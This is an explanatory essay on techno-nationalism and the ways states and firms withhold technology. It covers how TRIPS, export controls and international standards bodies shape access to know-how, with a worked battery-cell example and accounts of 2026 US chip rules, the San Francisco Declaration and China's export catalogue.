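# Techno-nationalism, withheld technology and global standards for responsible innovation

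## What withholding technology means and how global standards are made

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and prosperity depend on its control of key technologies. The term also covers policies based on that view, such as subsidies for domestic chip plants, bans on foreign takeovers and limits on what firms may sell abroad. Techno-globalism is the opposing view, that innovation now spreads across borders and gains most from open exchange. The two views disagree most about withholding technology, which means keeping others from using or understanding it by refusing a licence, keeping it secret, forbidding its export or classifying it. Engineers and officials from many countries try to agree on common standards for the same technologies, some to make products work together and others to ensure that the people who build them behave responsibly. Writing a standard requires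 people to share at least part of what they know. How much trouble withholding causes depends on what the holder keeps back and who helps write the standard.

### From Fairchild to the CHIPS Act

Yoshioka (1984) used the word "techno-nationalism" in *Science and Technology at the Turning-Point*, as the heading of a passage about Japan. Yoshioka described a system of technology with close links to private companies giving way to one shaped by national security. Park, in *The Review Article on Technonationalism*, traces the word to the American economist Robert Reich, who used it in 1987 to describe how the Reagan administration helped to stop a Japanese purchase of a California chip maker.

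Reich's case already contains most of the later argument. The chip maker was Fairchild Semiconductor, an ailing company whose former engineers had founded much of Silicon Valley. In October 1986 Fujitsu of Japan announced that it would buy control of Fairchild for $200 million. Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil services firm, had already owned the company since 1979. *The Fairchild Deal* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) recounts that Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige attacked the sale as a threat to national security, and that government lawyers looked for a legal ground to block it but found none. One official called the security issue "a red herring". Defence contractors accounted for between 35% and 45% of Fairchild's sales, but the company was nobody's sole supplier and did no classified work directly.

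A better-founded worry was that Fujitsu might keep the best chips for itself after a merger. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence for the United States, relied on supercomputers from the American firm Cray. Cray bought a vital type of fast chip from both Fairchild and Fujitsu, and Fujitsu also built supercomputers. So this early quarrel over techno-nationalism was partly about an American fear that a foreign company would withhold technology. Fujitsu dropped its bid in March 1987, and an American rival bought Fairchild for about half the price. Japan's trade minister called the intervention improper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wrong of U.S. to Stop Sale of Semiconductor Firm, Japanese Claim*.

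Japan also had a techno-nationalism, but it aimed to acquire technology rather than withhold it. Park summarises the work of Richard Samuels, who defined the term as a belief that technology is fundamental to national security, so a country must make foreign techniques its own, spread them among its firms and nurture them. Japanese governments followed that programme after 1945. It suits a country that is catching up, but it works only if someone abroad is willing to share the techniques. The same belief leads a country that is ahead to withhold its technology.

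Luo (2022) argues in *Illusions of techno-nationalism* that a new form of techno-nationalism has appeared, mixing geopolitics, economics, national security and ideology. Luo, a critic, says its supporters see the world as a zero-sum contest in which states use economic coercion, and overlook how far each country's technology depends on that of others. The think tank New America, also critical, defines techno-nationalism more narrowly in *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism* as the assumption that American and Chinese models of innovation are in competition and that national security should override other interests in technology policy.

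The standard example of withholding technology is the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $52 billion to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States. In *The rise of techno-geopolitical uncertainty*, Luo and Van Assche (2023) identify the act's "guardrails" as its main novelty. A company that takes the money may not materially expand its chip-making capacity in China for ten years without the Commerce Department's approval. Other countries attach conditions to chip subsidies, but as of early 2023 none had written a geopolitical purpose into them. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave the reasoning behind the policy when he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

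Security was already part of the argument in 1984 and 1987, but public funding on condition that the recipient not build in a rival's territory is harder to find in the earlier record. *Managing technological sovereignty*, a systematic review of research on chip policy, found that studies since 2018 overwhelmingly name techno-nationalism as the main driver of national strategies. That is evidence about how scholars explain policy. *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*, by the historian David Edgerton (2007), had already warned against reading too much into such labels. Both terms, it argues, stand for ideologies and poorly describe what governments do or how technology moves. A government can advocate one while its firms act in line with the other.

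### Four ways to hold a technology back

The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), or TRIPS, sets the international rules on patents and trade secrets. It requires WTO members to write certain minimum protections into their own law. The agreement dates from 1994 and took its present form with an amendment in 2017.

A patent is a temporary right to exclude others from an invention, granted in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Under Article 28, the owner of a patented product can stop anyone else from making, using, selling or importing it. Under Article 29, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a person skilled in the field to carry it out, so people in any country can read how it works. Protection lasts at least twenty years from filing. A patent applies only in countries that have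 granted it, which matters a good deal to countries where inventors seldom file.

A trade secret is valuable knowledge that the law protects only for as long as its holder keeps it confidential. Article 39 sets three conditions: the information is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because of that, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection has no expiry date and does not require publication, but it is weaker than a patent's. The holder can act against people who got the information by dishonest means, such as breaking a contract or inducing someone else to break one, but generally not against a rival who works it out independently.

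An export control is a state's ban on sending goods, software or know-how abroad, or its requirement that the sender first get a licence. The controlled product may still be on open sale at home, and its patents remain in public databases. The foreign buyer loses access to the product itself, and often to the manual, repairs and engineers' advice. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence; the Chinese telecoms company Huawei has been on it since May 2019.

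Classification withholds both the knowledge and the object. A government marks information as secret and makes it a crime to disclose it without permission. It can also impose secrecy on private inventions. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials may order an inventor to keep a patent application secret and may withhold the patent, which prevents the usual exchange of publication for exclusive rights.

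Firms own patents and trade secrets and will usually sell or license them for enough money. Governments decide on export controls and classification, and they can refuse a foreign buyer at any price. TRIPS does little to restrain governments. Article 73 lets each member withhold information if it judges that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It also lets members take measures they consider necessary for their security, but only measures concerning nuclear materials, arms and military supply, or war and other international emergencies.

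### A battery cell in two halves

Firms often combine these instruments, and the combination matters more than any one of them. Suppose a German company invents a battery cell with a new electrode material and patents the cell in Germany, Kenya and most large markets. It keeps the production process secret, including the order in which workers mix the electrode paste, the speed and temperature at which the coated foil dries, the humidity of the room, and the slow first charges that form a protective film inside each cell. A Kenyan firm then buys a licence to the patent.

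The Kenyan firm gets permission to make and sell the cell without fear of a lawsuit, along with a patent document it could have read for free, but it does not get the manufacturing process. Suppose materials and labour cost $10 a cell. If 95 of every 100 cells pass inspection in the German plant, each good cell costs $10.53. If 60 of every 100 pass in the Kenyan plant, each good cell costs $16.67, before the royalty. These figures are invented, but new manufacturers commonly have higher costs because they scrap more of what they make. Some of the failures may also be dangerous, because a badly dried electrode or a rushed first charge can lead to a short circuit months later.

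The firm probably could not find the missing half in the patent. Article 29 lets a country require the applicant to disclose the best method the inventor knew, but only as of the filing date or an earlier priority date, and much of what makes a factory run well is learned later, on the production line. Taking a German cell apart would reveal its chemistry and dimensions but very little about the drying schedule. The firm could pay extra for a know-how agreement, with training and visiting engineers, if the German company is willing to sell one. Such agreements can carry terms that hurt the buyer later. Article 40 lets governments forbid some of these, such as a clause that obliges the licensee to hand back its own improvements exclusively to the licensor. If the German government restricted exports of the coating machines, even a willing seller could not complete the deal.

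This is the difference between a licence and technology transfer, which passes know-how, rights and skills to people who can then use and adapt the technology. Transfer also requires the receiving country to have trained engineers, suppliers, testing laboratories and firms able to borrow, which economists call its absorptive capacity. A country without them would gain little from full disclosure of the German process.

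The Kenyan government has some room to act under what lawyers call the TRIPS flexibilities. These include strict tests of what may receive a patent, and compulsory licences, which are permission from a government to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, for payment. Under Article 31, the applicant must first have tried to get an ordinary licence on reasonable terms, though the government can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The licence cannot be exclusive, the owner must receive adequate payment, and production must mainly supply the home market. Article 31*bis*, the 2017 amendment, relaxes the home-market rule for medicines so that one country can produce for another that lacks the factories. For semiconductors, a government may grant a compulsory licence only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive conduct.

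A compulsory licence would give the Kenyan firm only the patent rights it had already bought. Article 31 of the TRIPS Agreement, which allows such licences, covers "the subject matter of a patent" and so doesn't extend to the parts of the battery technology kept secret. Article 39, which protects trade secrets, has no equivalent provision for compulsory licensing, and lawyers dispute how far a government could go in ordering a company to reveal them.

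Supporters of wider transfer often appeal to the aims of the WTO agreement. Article 7 says that intellectual property protection *should* contribute to innovation and to the transfer and spread of technology, in ways that benefit both producers and users of knowledge. Under Article 8, members *may* act to protect public health, promote sectors vital to their development and prevent abuses of patents, as long as their measures comply with the rest of the agreement. These articles help lawyers interpret the others, but on their own they don't oblige anyone to transfer technology.

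Article 66.2 of TRIPS requires developed countries to give their firms and institutions incentives to encourage technology transfer to least developed countries, a group that the United Nations lists. A government can meet this duty even if no technology is transferred. Kenya would not benefit because it is not on the UN list. It is a developing country, a status that WTO members claim for themselves. Least developed countries also have an exemption from most of TRIPS, which the members have extended to July 2034. Other developing countries must apply the agreement in full. They have also lost the protection of a moratorium, now lapsed, on complaints against members accused of depriving others of expected benefits without breaking any TRIPS rule.

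### Who writes a standard

Standards matter here because the Kenyan cells will need to work with other people's chargers and pass their safety tests. A standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out common rules or characteristics for repeated use, and compliance is voluntary. De facto standards are practices that become the norm without such a document because a product is so widely used.

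The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, which is a private association in the United States and a government agency in China. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical goods, including batteries, works through national committees in much the same way, and the two run a joint committee on information technology. A standard usually begins when a national member proposes one. The members who take part in the relevant committee vote on the proposal, and a handful of them must also commit experts. Those experts draft the text in a working group, and the committee comments on it. All national members can then vote on the draft, which passes if it wins two-thirds of the votes of the countries taking part in the committee and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. The process commonly takes about three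 years.

Kenya's vote counts as much as Germany's in that last ballot. By then, though, experts have settled most of the text, and they are mostly company employees whose employers pay for their time and travel. A country with no battery industry can vote on a battery standard but will have had little say in writing it.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments. Companies and universities can join as a lesser class of member and do much of the drafting, but governments decide on standards with policy or regulatory implications. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) wrote the specifications for 4G and 5G mobile networks. It is a partnership of seven regional standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, India, South Korea and Japan, and its working members are mostly companies that belong to one of the seven. Their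 engineers submit written technical proposals, debate them and try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can vote, and a proposal needs 71% of the vote to pass. Countries have no seats in 3GPP, so a government that wants influence there needs firms with something to propose.

Engineers who propose a method to 3GPP have often patented it first. If the group adopts the method, the patent becomes standard-essential, so anyone who follows the standard must use the patented method. The owner could then wait until phone makers had built their products around the standard and charge far more for a licence than the invention was worth beforehand, which economists call hold-up. To prevent this, standards bodies ask owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, 3GPP's European partner looks for an alternative technology and can stop work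 on that part of the standard. ISO, IEC and ITU share a policy that a standard must leave out a patented method if its owner will not license it either for free or on reasonable terms.

The promise does not fix a price, so courts have had to set one. They can look at comparable licences, or they can decide what all the essential patents together should cost and give each owner a share. If a court decided that a fair total for a standard was 8% of a phone's price, an owner with 2% of the essential patents would get 0.16%, or 32 cents on a $200 phone. Non-discriminatory means that firms in a similar position get similar terms, which helps a small manufacturer in a poor country that could not bargain with a large patent owner on its own. But FRAND covers only patents, so if a standard required the German cell design, the Kenyan firm could insist on a licence but would still not learn how to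 dry the electrodes. The promise also does not override export controls.

### How a voluntary document acquires legal force

A second WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, gives these documents much of their influence. Article 2.4 requires governments to base compulsory product rules on relevant international standards where they exist, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, a rule that follows the standard for an aim such as safety or health is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless another member shows otherwise. A country that follows the standard is therefore less likely to have to defend its rule.

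Peru relied on this rule in a dispute over sardines. The European Union had reserved the name for a species caught mainly in European waters, although an international food standard allowed related species to use it with a qualifier. In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the EU. They also held that a standard can count even if it was not adopted by consensus. A country that was outvoted in a committee, or absent from it, may therefore be legally obliged to base its rules on the resulting standard. Article 12.4 gives developing countries some relief, because they should not be expected to base their rules on international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs.

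The treaty concerns goods. Its hold is weaker on services, and on standards about how an organisation conducts itself.

### Standards for products and standards for conduct

Technical standards make products work together, and they largely enforce themselves. A phone that departs from the 5G specification cannot connect, and its maker finds out at once. Standards for conduct set out how an organisation ought to behave. The main example for artificial intelligence is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it must set a policy on AI, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The standard sets no maximum error rate and rules out no uses. An outside auditor can certify compliance, but the certificate covers the management process, so two certified companies could run systems that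 differ greatly in safety. Battery safety standards fall between the two types. They require a cell to survive crushing, overheating and overcharging, which a laboratory can test without knowing how the factory made the cell.

Much of the thinking about what conduct to ask of innovators is called responsible innovation, which means steering research and new products by anticipating harms, reflecting on aims, including those affected and responding to them. René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked at the European Commission, noted in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013) that the term had no agreed definition. His own became the usual one, and he restated it in von Schomberg (2019), *Why Responsible Innovation?*. It describes "a transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and others in society become responsive to one another. They answer to each other for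 whether the innovation process and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

The last of those tests is the most demanding. Von Schomberg argues that governments already check new products for safety, quality and efficacy but let the market decide whether anyone needs them. He wants public debate about the aims of innovation to influence policy. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out four dimensions of responsible innovation that researchers now use more than any others: anticipation of possible effects, reflexivity about one's own assumptions and commitments, inclusion of people outside the laboratory, and responsiveness, the readiness to change course. These dimensions can conflict, for instance when a wider group of participants raises concerns that a project cannot act on.

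Standards committees are an obvious place to apply this. Wiarda, Giannelos and van de Kaa (2025) write in *An editorial on responsible standardisation* that standards can help to align innovation with society if the people who write them follow the same principles. Making standards this way is called responsible standardisation. A committee would have to ask what a standard might do before the text is final, be open about which companies' interests are in it, involve the countries and groups that will live with it, and revise it when it fails. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which gives some opening for revision. Committees are further from including all the affected countries and groups, given who pays for the experts.

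### Three routes from withholding to standards

Withholding a technology can change a standard by limiting who can contribute to it. Committees rely on proposals from people who have worked with the technology. Engineers who have never had access to it have little to propose, and they are less likely to notice when someone else's proposal would favour one company or fail in a hot climate. Withholding also limits the holder, because a firm cannot keep a method secret and also have a committee write it into an open standard. A firm that wants its method adopted therefore generally patents it and promises to license it on FRAND terms.

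Secrecy hinders the next steps, disclosure and checking, far more for standards of conduct than for technical standards. An auditor who wants to know whether a company assessed its risks properly needs to see records that the company may regard as trade secrets or that a government has classified. Von Schomberg recalls that in the 1950s and 1960s operators' contracts for nuclear power stations were kept closed to protect intellectual property, while the plants were built with little democratic scrutiny. AI developers differ widely in how much they let outsiders inspect. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it and test it, whereas outsiders can examine a closed model only as far as its owner allows. TRIPS contains an arrangement that combines secrecy with inspection. Under Article 39.3, when a government requires unpublished test data before it approves certain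 new medicines or farm chemicals, it must guard the data against disclosure, except where disclosure is necessary to protect the public or other steps prevent unfair commercial use. The regulator can therefore check data that competitors cannot see. This works because a company needs the regulator's approval to sell, whereas it does not need a certificate for a voluntary standard in quite the same way.

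Withholding a technology may also affect who agrees to comply with a standard. A government whose firms cannot obtain the technology may see little reason to accept others' rules for it, and may prefer to write its own. However, it may have to accept them in practice if its exporters sell into markets where buyers ask for the certificate. The Kenyan battery maker would be glad to meet the international safety standard, but may not be able to without the German process.

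## The case for protecting technology

People who want technology protected usually hold one of two views, and some hold both. Some think the state should decide which foreigners may have a technology. Others think the inventor should decide, using a patent or trade secret that foreign courts will enforce, and that the state should allow the sale. Both camps talk about theft and leadership, so they sound alike, but an official who cares about national control may forbid a deal that a company with strong patents wants to sign.

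### The security argument

The argument for national control starts with the minority of technologies that significantly affect the balance of power between states. A state that lets a rival have one may be unable to undo the damage. Uranium enrichment is probably the best example. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch engineering firm, copied designs for the centrifuges that a British, Dutch and West German consortium used to make nuclear fuel. Pakistan built its bomb with machines based on them, and Khan's network went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A patent would have been useless against Khan, because a court can award damages for a copied invention but cannot take back the knowledge.

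The next step is to establish misuse, which is harder for technologies with many uses. A data centre full of AI chips can train a program that recommends videos or one that helps design weapons, and the company that sold the chips will seldom know which. Supporters of chip controls therefore look at who the customer is and which government could give that customer orders.

Supporters also argue that a technological lead helps protect a country's values. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up, described the rivalry with China in its 2021 final report as a contest of values as well as technology. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and proposed exporting complete American AI systems to allies. The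 supplier of a camera network initially chooses what it records and who can access the recordings. A country that is well ahead can also justify delaying a product for another month of safety tests much more easily than a country level with its rival.

Finally, a country with a lead can offer access on conditions. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies keep advanced chips from its adversaries, build up a lead, and then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition's aims. The Biden administration tried something similar in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the officials behind the rule wanted the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips to go to buyers and countries that accepted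 certain safety and security measures. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The claim about values is the weakest part of this argument. A supplier's conditions bind only customers who cannot buy elsewhere, so the claim holds only if the supplier's lead is large and lasting. This helps explain why Jake Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible.

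### The American rule on remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But Chinese companies that could not import a chip could often rent time on one in a data centre elsewhere. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the restrictions.

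The rule requires a licence for anyone, anywhere, who supplies advanced American chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai therefore counts as Chinese. BIS (2026) had already taken this approach to direct sales in guidance issued on 31 May, which told exporters that the licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, wherever the chips are going.

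BIS sets a numerical threshold for "significant", based on a chip's "total processing performance". This is roughly the trillions of operations the chip can perform in a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Leading AI developers train their models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so the rule applies even to fairly small customers. BIS also adds data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads as one system. Three such data centres that each rent 700 H200s to Chinese companies would be below the threshold individually but well over it together.

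Morrison Foerster lists several other features that extend the rule's reach. American export law usually exempts foreign products with a small share of American content, but this rule does not. It also applies when the owner of a data centre changes its use years after the original sale. Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt. All five countries have described themselves as developing countries at the WTO, though Brazil and Singapore recently began forgoing some of the benefits of that status.

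The same government nevertheless allows some sales of advanced chips to China. Since 15 January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to export the H200 and similar products case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, lists the conditions as proof of sufficient supply for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exported chips may have no more than half the total processing performance of those shipped for use in the United States. Exporters must also confirm that the chips will not go to military or intelligence users, and give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries.

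These conditions show that a country with a lead can attach terms to access, but the terms concern supply, the chips themselves and the identity of users. They do not require a buyer to test its AI systems for safety or to respect anyone's rights. The November rule also removes most of what remained of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, the trained parameters of an AI system. American practice in 2026 is therefore good evidence that a lead brings security guarantees, but very little evidence that it brings responsible innovation.

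### Ten governments and a broad definition

On 15 November 2026, the day BIS announced its rule, the United States and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), drawing on a State Department press release, lists the other signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. By signing, Singapore promised to help safeguard sensitive technology in the same week that BIS began to require licences for chips going there.

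The signatories agreed that they want to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or acquisition by hostile actors could bring a military or intelligence advantage, create "undue economic leverage" or endanger national and economic security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, energy networks and digital platforms. The governments also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own controls and proposed five working groups.

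Khan's centrifuges would easily fit this definition, but so would many other products. Almost any successful product gives its maker some economic leverage, and the text offers no obvious way to tell when that leverage becomes undue. The case for secrecy is much weaker for port software than for uranium enrichment, and a definition that covers both makes it easy to use the stronger case to justify secrecy about the software.

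So far the accord commits its signatories to little. ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, notes that they have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign that week. A few days earlier, however, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported that EU countries objected to the vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to make their own regulations.

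China's foreign ministry replied that AI is the common property of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". The newspaper belongs to China's Ministry of Science and Technology, which helps write the country's own list of technologies that may not be exported.

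### China's catalogue

China has published a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export since 2001. According to a commerce ministry spokesperson's explanation, given in English in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025), nobody may export a prohibited technology, exporters need a licence for a restricted one, and they may export any other technology once they have registered the contract. Export means passing technology out of China by trade, investment or cooperation, so it covers a company that builds a factory overseas and brings its own process.

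CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the official grounds on which the government may ban or restrict an export: to safeguard national security, the public interest or public morality, to protect health, safety or the environment, or to comply with Chinese law or treaties. Industrial advantage is not among them. Yet the July 2025 revision added processes for making lithium iron phosphate and related battery electrode materials, along with several ways of extracting lithium. The ministry's spokesperson mentioned their growing use in "sensitive sectors", but also said the revision aimed to safeguard "national economic security and development interests". CSET interprets the additions as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in these technologies.

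This matters for the Kenyan battery maker in the earlier example, which had a patent licence but did not know how to dry the electrodes. Chinese firms make most of the world's lithium iron phosphate cells, so they would be the natural ones to ask. Under rules in force since July 2025, a Chinese supplier of electrode material would need a licence from the Chinese government to teach its process to the Kenyan firm.

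On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published a draft of a much larger revision, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Xie and Huang (2026) reported the details for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and processes for making perovskite solar modules. Exports of another 26 would need licences, including AI tools that help to find software vulnerabilities, and the engineering of polysilicon production lines with an annual capacity of 30,000 tonnes or more. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions a proposed ban on core technologies of large AI models trained on sensitive national data.

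The commerce ministry's reasons for the AI entries closely resemble the American ones. Its spokesperson said that attackers could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, that it could endanger national security in the hands of non-state actors or malicious entities, and that the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. For solar power, the spokesperson stressed how narrow the list was but named no comparable danger. Chinese experts interviewed by Global Times were franker and spoke of keeping core technologies from leaving the country now that China sells technology as well as buying it.

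The draft is also more selective than a ban. Technology that is already open source or in published papers would stay outside the controls. Foreigners could still use a restricted AI model over the internet, but a company that installed one on a foreign customer's own computers would need a licence. Exports for open-source projects, joint research abroad and participation in international standards would get near-automatic licences. This suggests that even a government that supports controls expected ordinary licensing to get in the way of writing standards. The ministry also promised easier exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making with members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes.

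### Technological sovereignty

Countries that are trying to catch up make their own argument for national control, usually under the name of technological sovereignty, and it starts from their dependence on foreign suppliers. A country that must buy a technology abroad has to accept the seller's rules, and may lose the supply altogether after an unrelated dispute.

Chinese planners have long held this view. In the government's 15-year science and technology plan of 2006, they wrote that China could not buy the core technologies on which its economy and security depended. Xi Jinping told the country's leading scientists in 2018 that nobody could obtain such technologies by asking, buying or begging. The five-year plan of 2021 made self-reliance in science and technology a strategic support for national development.

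India reached a similar conclusion partly through its space programme. In the early 1990s it agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines from Russia, along with the know-how to make them. The United States objected that the technology could help to build missiles and imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies. Russia then supplied finished engines without the know-how, and India did not fly its own successfully until 2014. India's draft *Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*, published in December 2020, made technological self-reliance one of its main goals. When the cabinet approved money for AI computing and research in March 2024, it said the programme would ensure the country's "tech sovereignty".

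The battery example shows why even a modest domestic industry could help. The imported German cell costs $10.53 to make, and the Kenyan one costs $16.67. If the German firm sells at cost, Kenyan buyers save $6.14 a cell, so they would accept inspections, an exclusive contract or foreign data rules as long as these conditions cost them less than that. If the Kenyan plant improves until 80% of its cells pass inspection, its cost falls to $12.50, and buyers will reject any foreign terms that cost them more than $1.97 a cell. The Kenyan firm still has the worse product and may never sell many cells, but it has cut the foreign supplier's power to impose rules by about two-thirds. This is also why a leading country wants to preserve the gap.

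Rich countries feel this too. France is among the sharpest critics of Pax Silica and has called it an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's Global Times. In the same article, Ding Chun, an economist at Fudan University, warned that American rules could bind European firms outside the United States and push them to buy more American products. The European Commission says Pax Silica's founding declaration is a political statement with no legal force.

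India is cooperating with the United States while still seeking self-reliance. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted that India was not a founding member, but it has since joined and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Indian ministers presumably think American chips are the quickest way to become self-reliant. They may be right, but the choice exposes a difficulty in the sovereignty argument, because a country that lacks a technology usually has to learn it from someone who can set terms for as long as the learning takes.

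### Exclusive rights and open trade

Defenders of strong intellectual property worry instead that nobody will pay to invent things that others can copy. Suppose that the German firm spent $300 million developing its cell, which costs about $10 to make, and can sell 100 million of them while the patent lasts. If rivals copy the design immediately, competition pushes the price down towards $10 and the firm never recovers its investment. With a patent it can charge $14, earn $400 million above production costs and make a profit of $100 million. If half of all such projects fail, each success must also cover the cost of a failure, so the firm needs to earn $600 million above production costs, which requires a price of $16. These figures are invented and ignore the buyers lost at higher prices, but they show why investors in risky research care so much about exclusivity.

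A country might prefer not to grant patents. If Kenyans buy one cell in every hundred, refusing to protect the design saves them $6 million and costs the inventor 1% of its earnings, which will hardly change its plans. But if every country reasons like that, the research does not happen. This is the basic case for a treaty such as TRIPS, which sets minimum standards for everyone. In 1991 the economists Ishac Diwan and Dani Rodrik added that poor countries have their own reason to protect inventions. They may need different ones from rich countries, such as a cell that survives high temperatures, and firms are unlikely to develop these for markets where anyone can copy the result.

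Patents matter far more in some industries than in others. For a 1986 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 manufacturers what share of their recent inventions they would not have developed without patent protection. The answer was 60% in pharmaceuticals, 38% in chemicals, 11% in electrical equipment, and zero in motor vehicles, office equipment, rubber and textiles. These figures are executives' guesses from 40 years ago, but the executives had little reason to play down the value of their patents. The incentive argument seems strong for vaccines and much weaker for electronics, where firms often rely on speed and secrecy.

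Patents are also meant to spread knowledge, though the battery example showed how much they can leave out. Weakening them may drive firms into secrecy. A better argument for patents than publication is that they help firms sell what they know. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its worth until the seller reveals it, and then they have no need to pay. With a patent, the German firm can explain its cell to the Kenyan one and still sue if the Kenyan firm uses it without a licence.

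Ashish Arora (1995) extended the point to know-how that no patent covers. The licensor can teach the process in stages, with a payment due after each one. A buyer that has learned everything could skip the last payment, but it would then lose the right to use the patented part, without which the rest is worth little. In his account, strong patents make it safe to sell what the patents omit, such as the drying schedule and visits from engineers.

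Keith Maskus, an economist who has long studied intellectual property and trade, similarly argues that a firm that fears copying will export finished goods, produce abroad only in wholly owned subsidiaries, or send its older technology. It is more willing to license to local companies where it trusts the courts. In a survey of American firms that Mansfield published in 1994, only about a fifth said that protection strongly affected decisions to open a sales office abroad, compared with four-fifths for a research laboratory. Those were stated intentions, which may differ from what the firms actually did. Maskus does not think that patent law is enough, and says that countries also need skilled workers, competition and open markets.

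The United States, Switzerland and the EU have been the most persistent advocates of protecting technology at the WTO. In 2018 the United States complained that Chinese law let a joint venture partner keep using a foreign firm's patented technology after their contract ended, and imposed worse terms on foreign licensors than on Chinese ones. The EU brought a similar case. China repealed several of the disputed rules in March 2019. The United States and Switzerland also opposed the moratorium on complaints about lost benefits, which most other members supported.

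The pandemic tested how firmly governments that favour strong patent protection held to their position. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending much of the TRIPS agreement for Covid-19 products. Switzerland, the home of Roche and Novartis, opposed the idea and argued that intellectual property had made possible the partnerships producing vaccines. In June 2021 the EU proposed instead to limit export restrictions, encourage companies to license voluntarily and clarify the rules on compulsory licences. This plan represents the position well because it combines respect for patents with trade across borders. The United States had already departed from the position in May 2021, when the Biden administration backed a waiver for vaccines while insisting that it still believed strongly in intellectual property.

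### When the state forbids the sale

The two arguments conflict whenever a company wants to sell to a customer its government distrusts. In May 2019, the Trump administration restricted American sales to Huawei through the Entity List while it was pressing China at the WTO to treat American licensors better.

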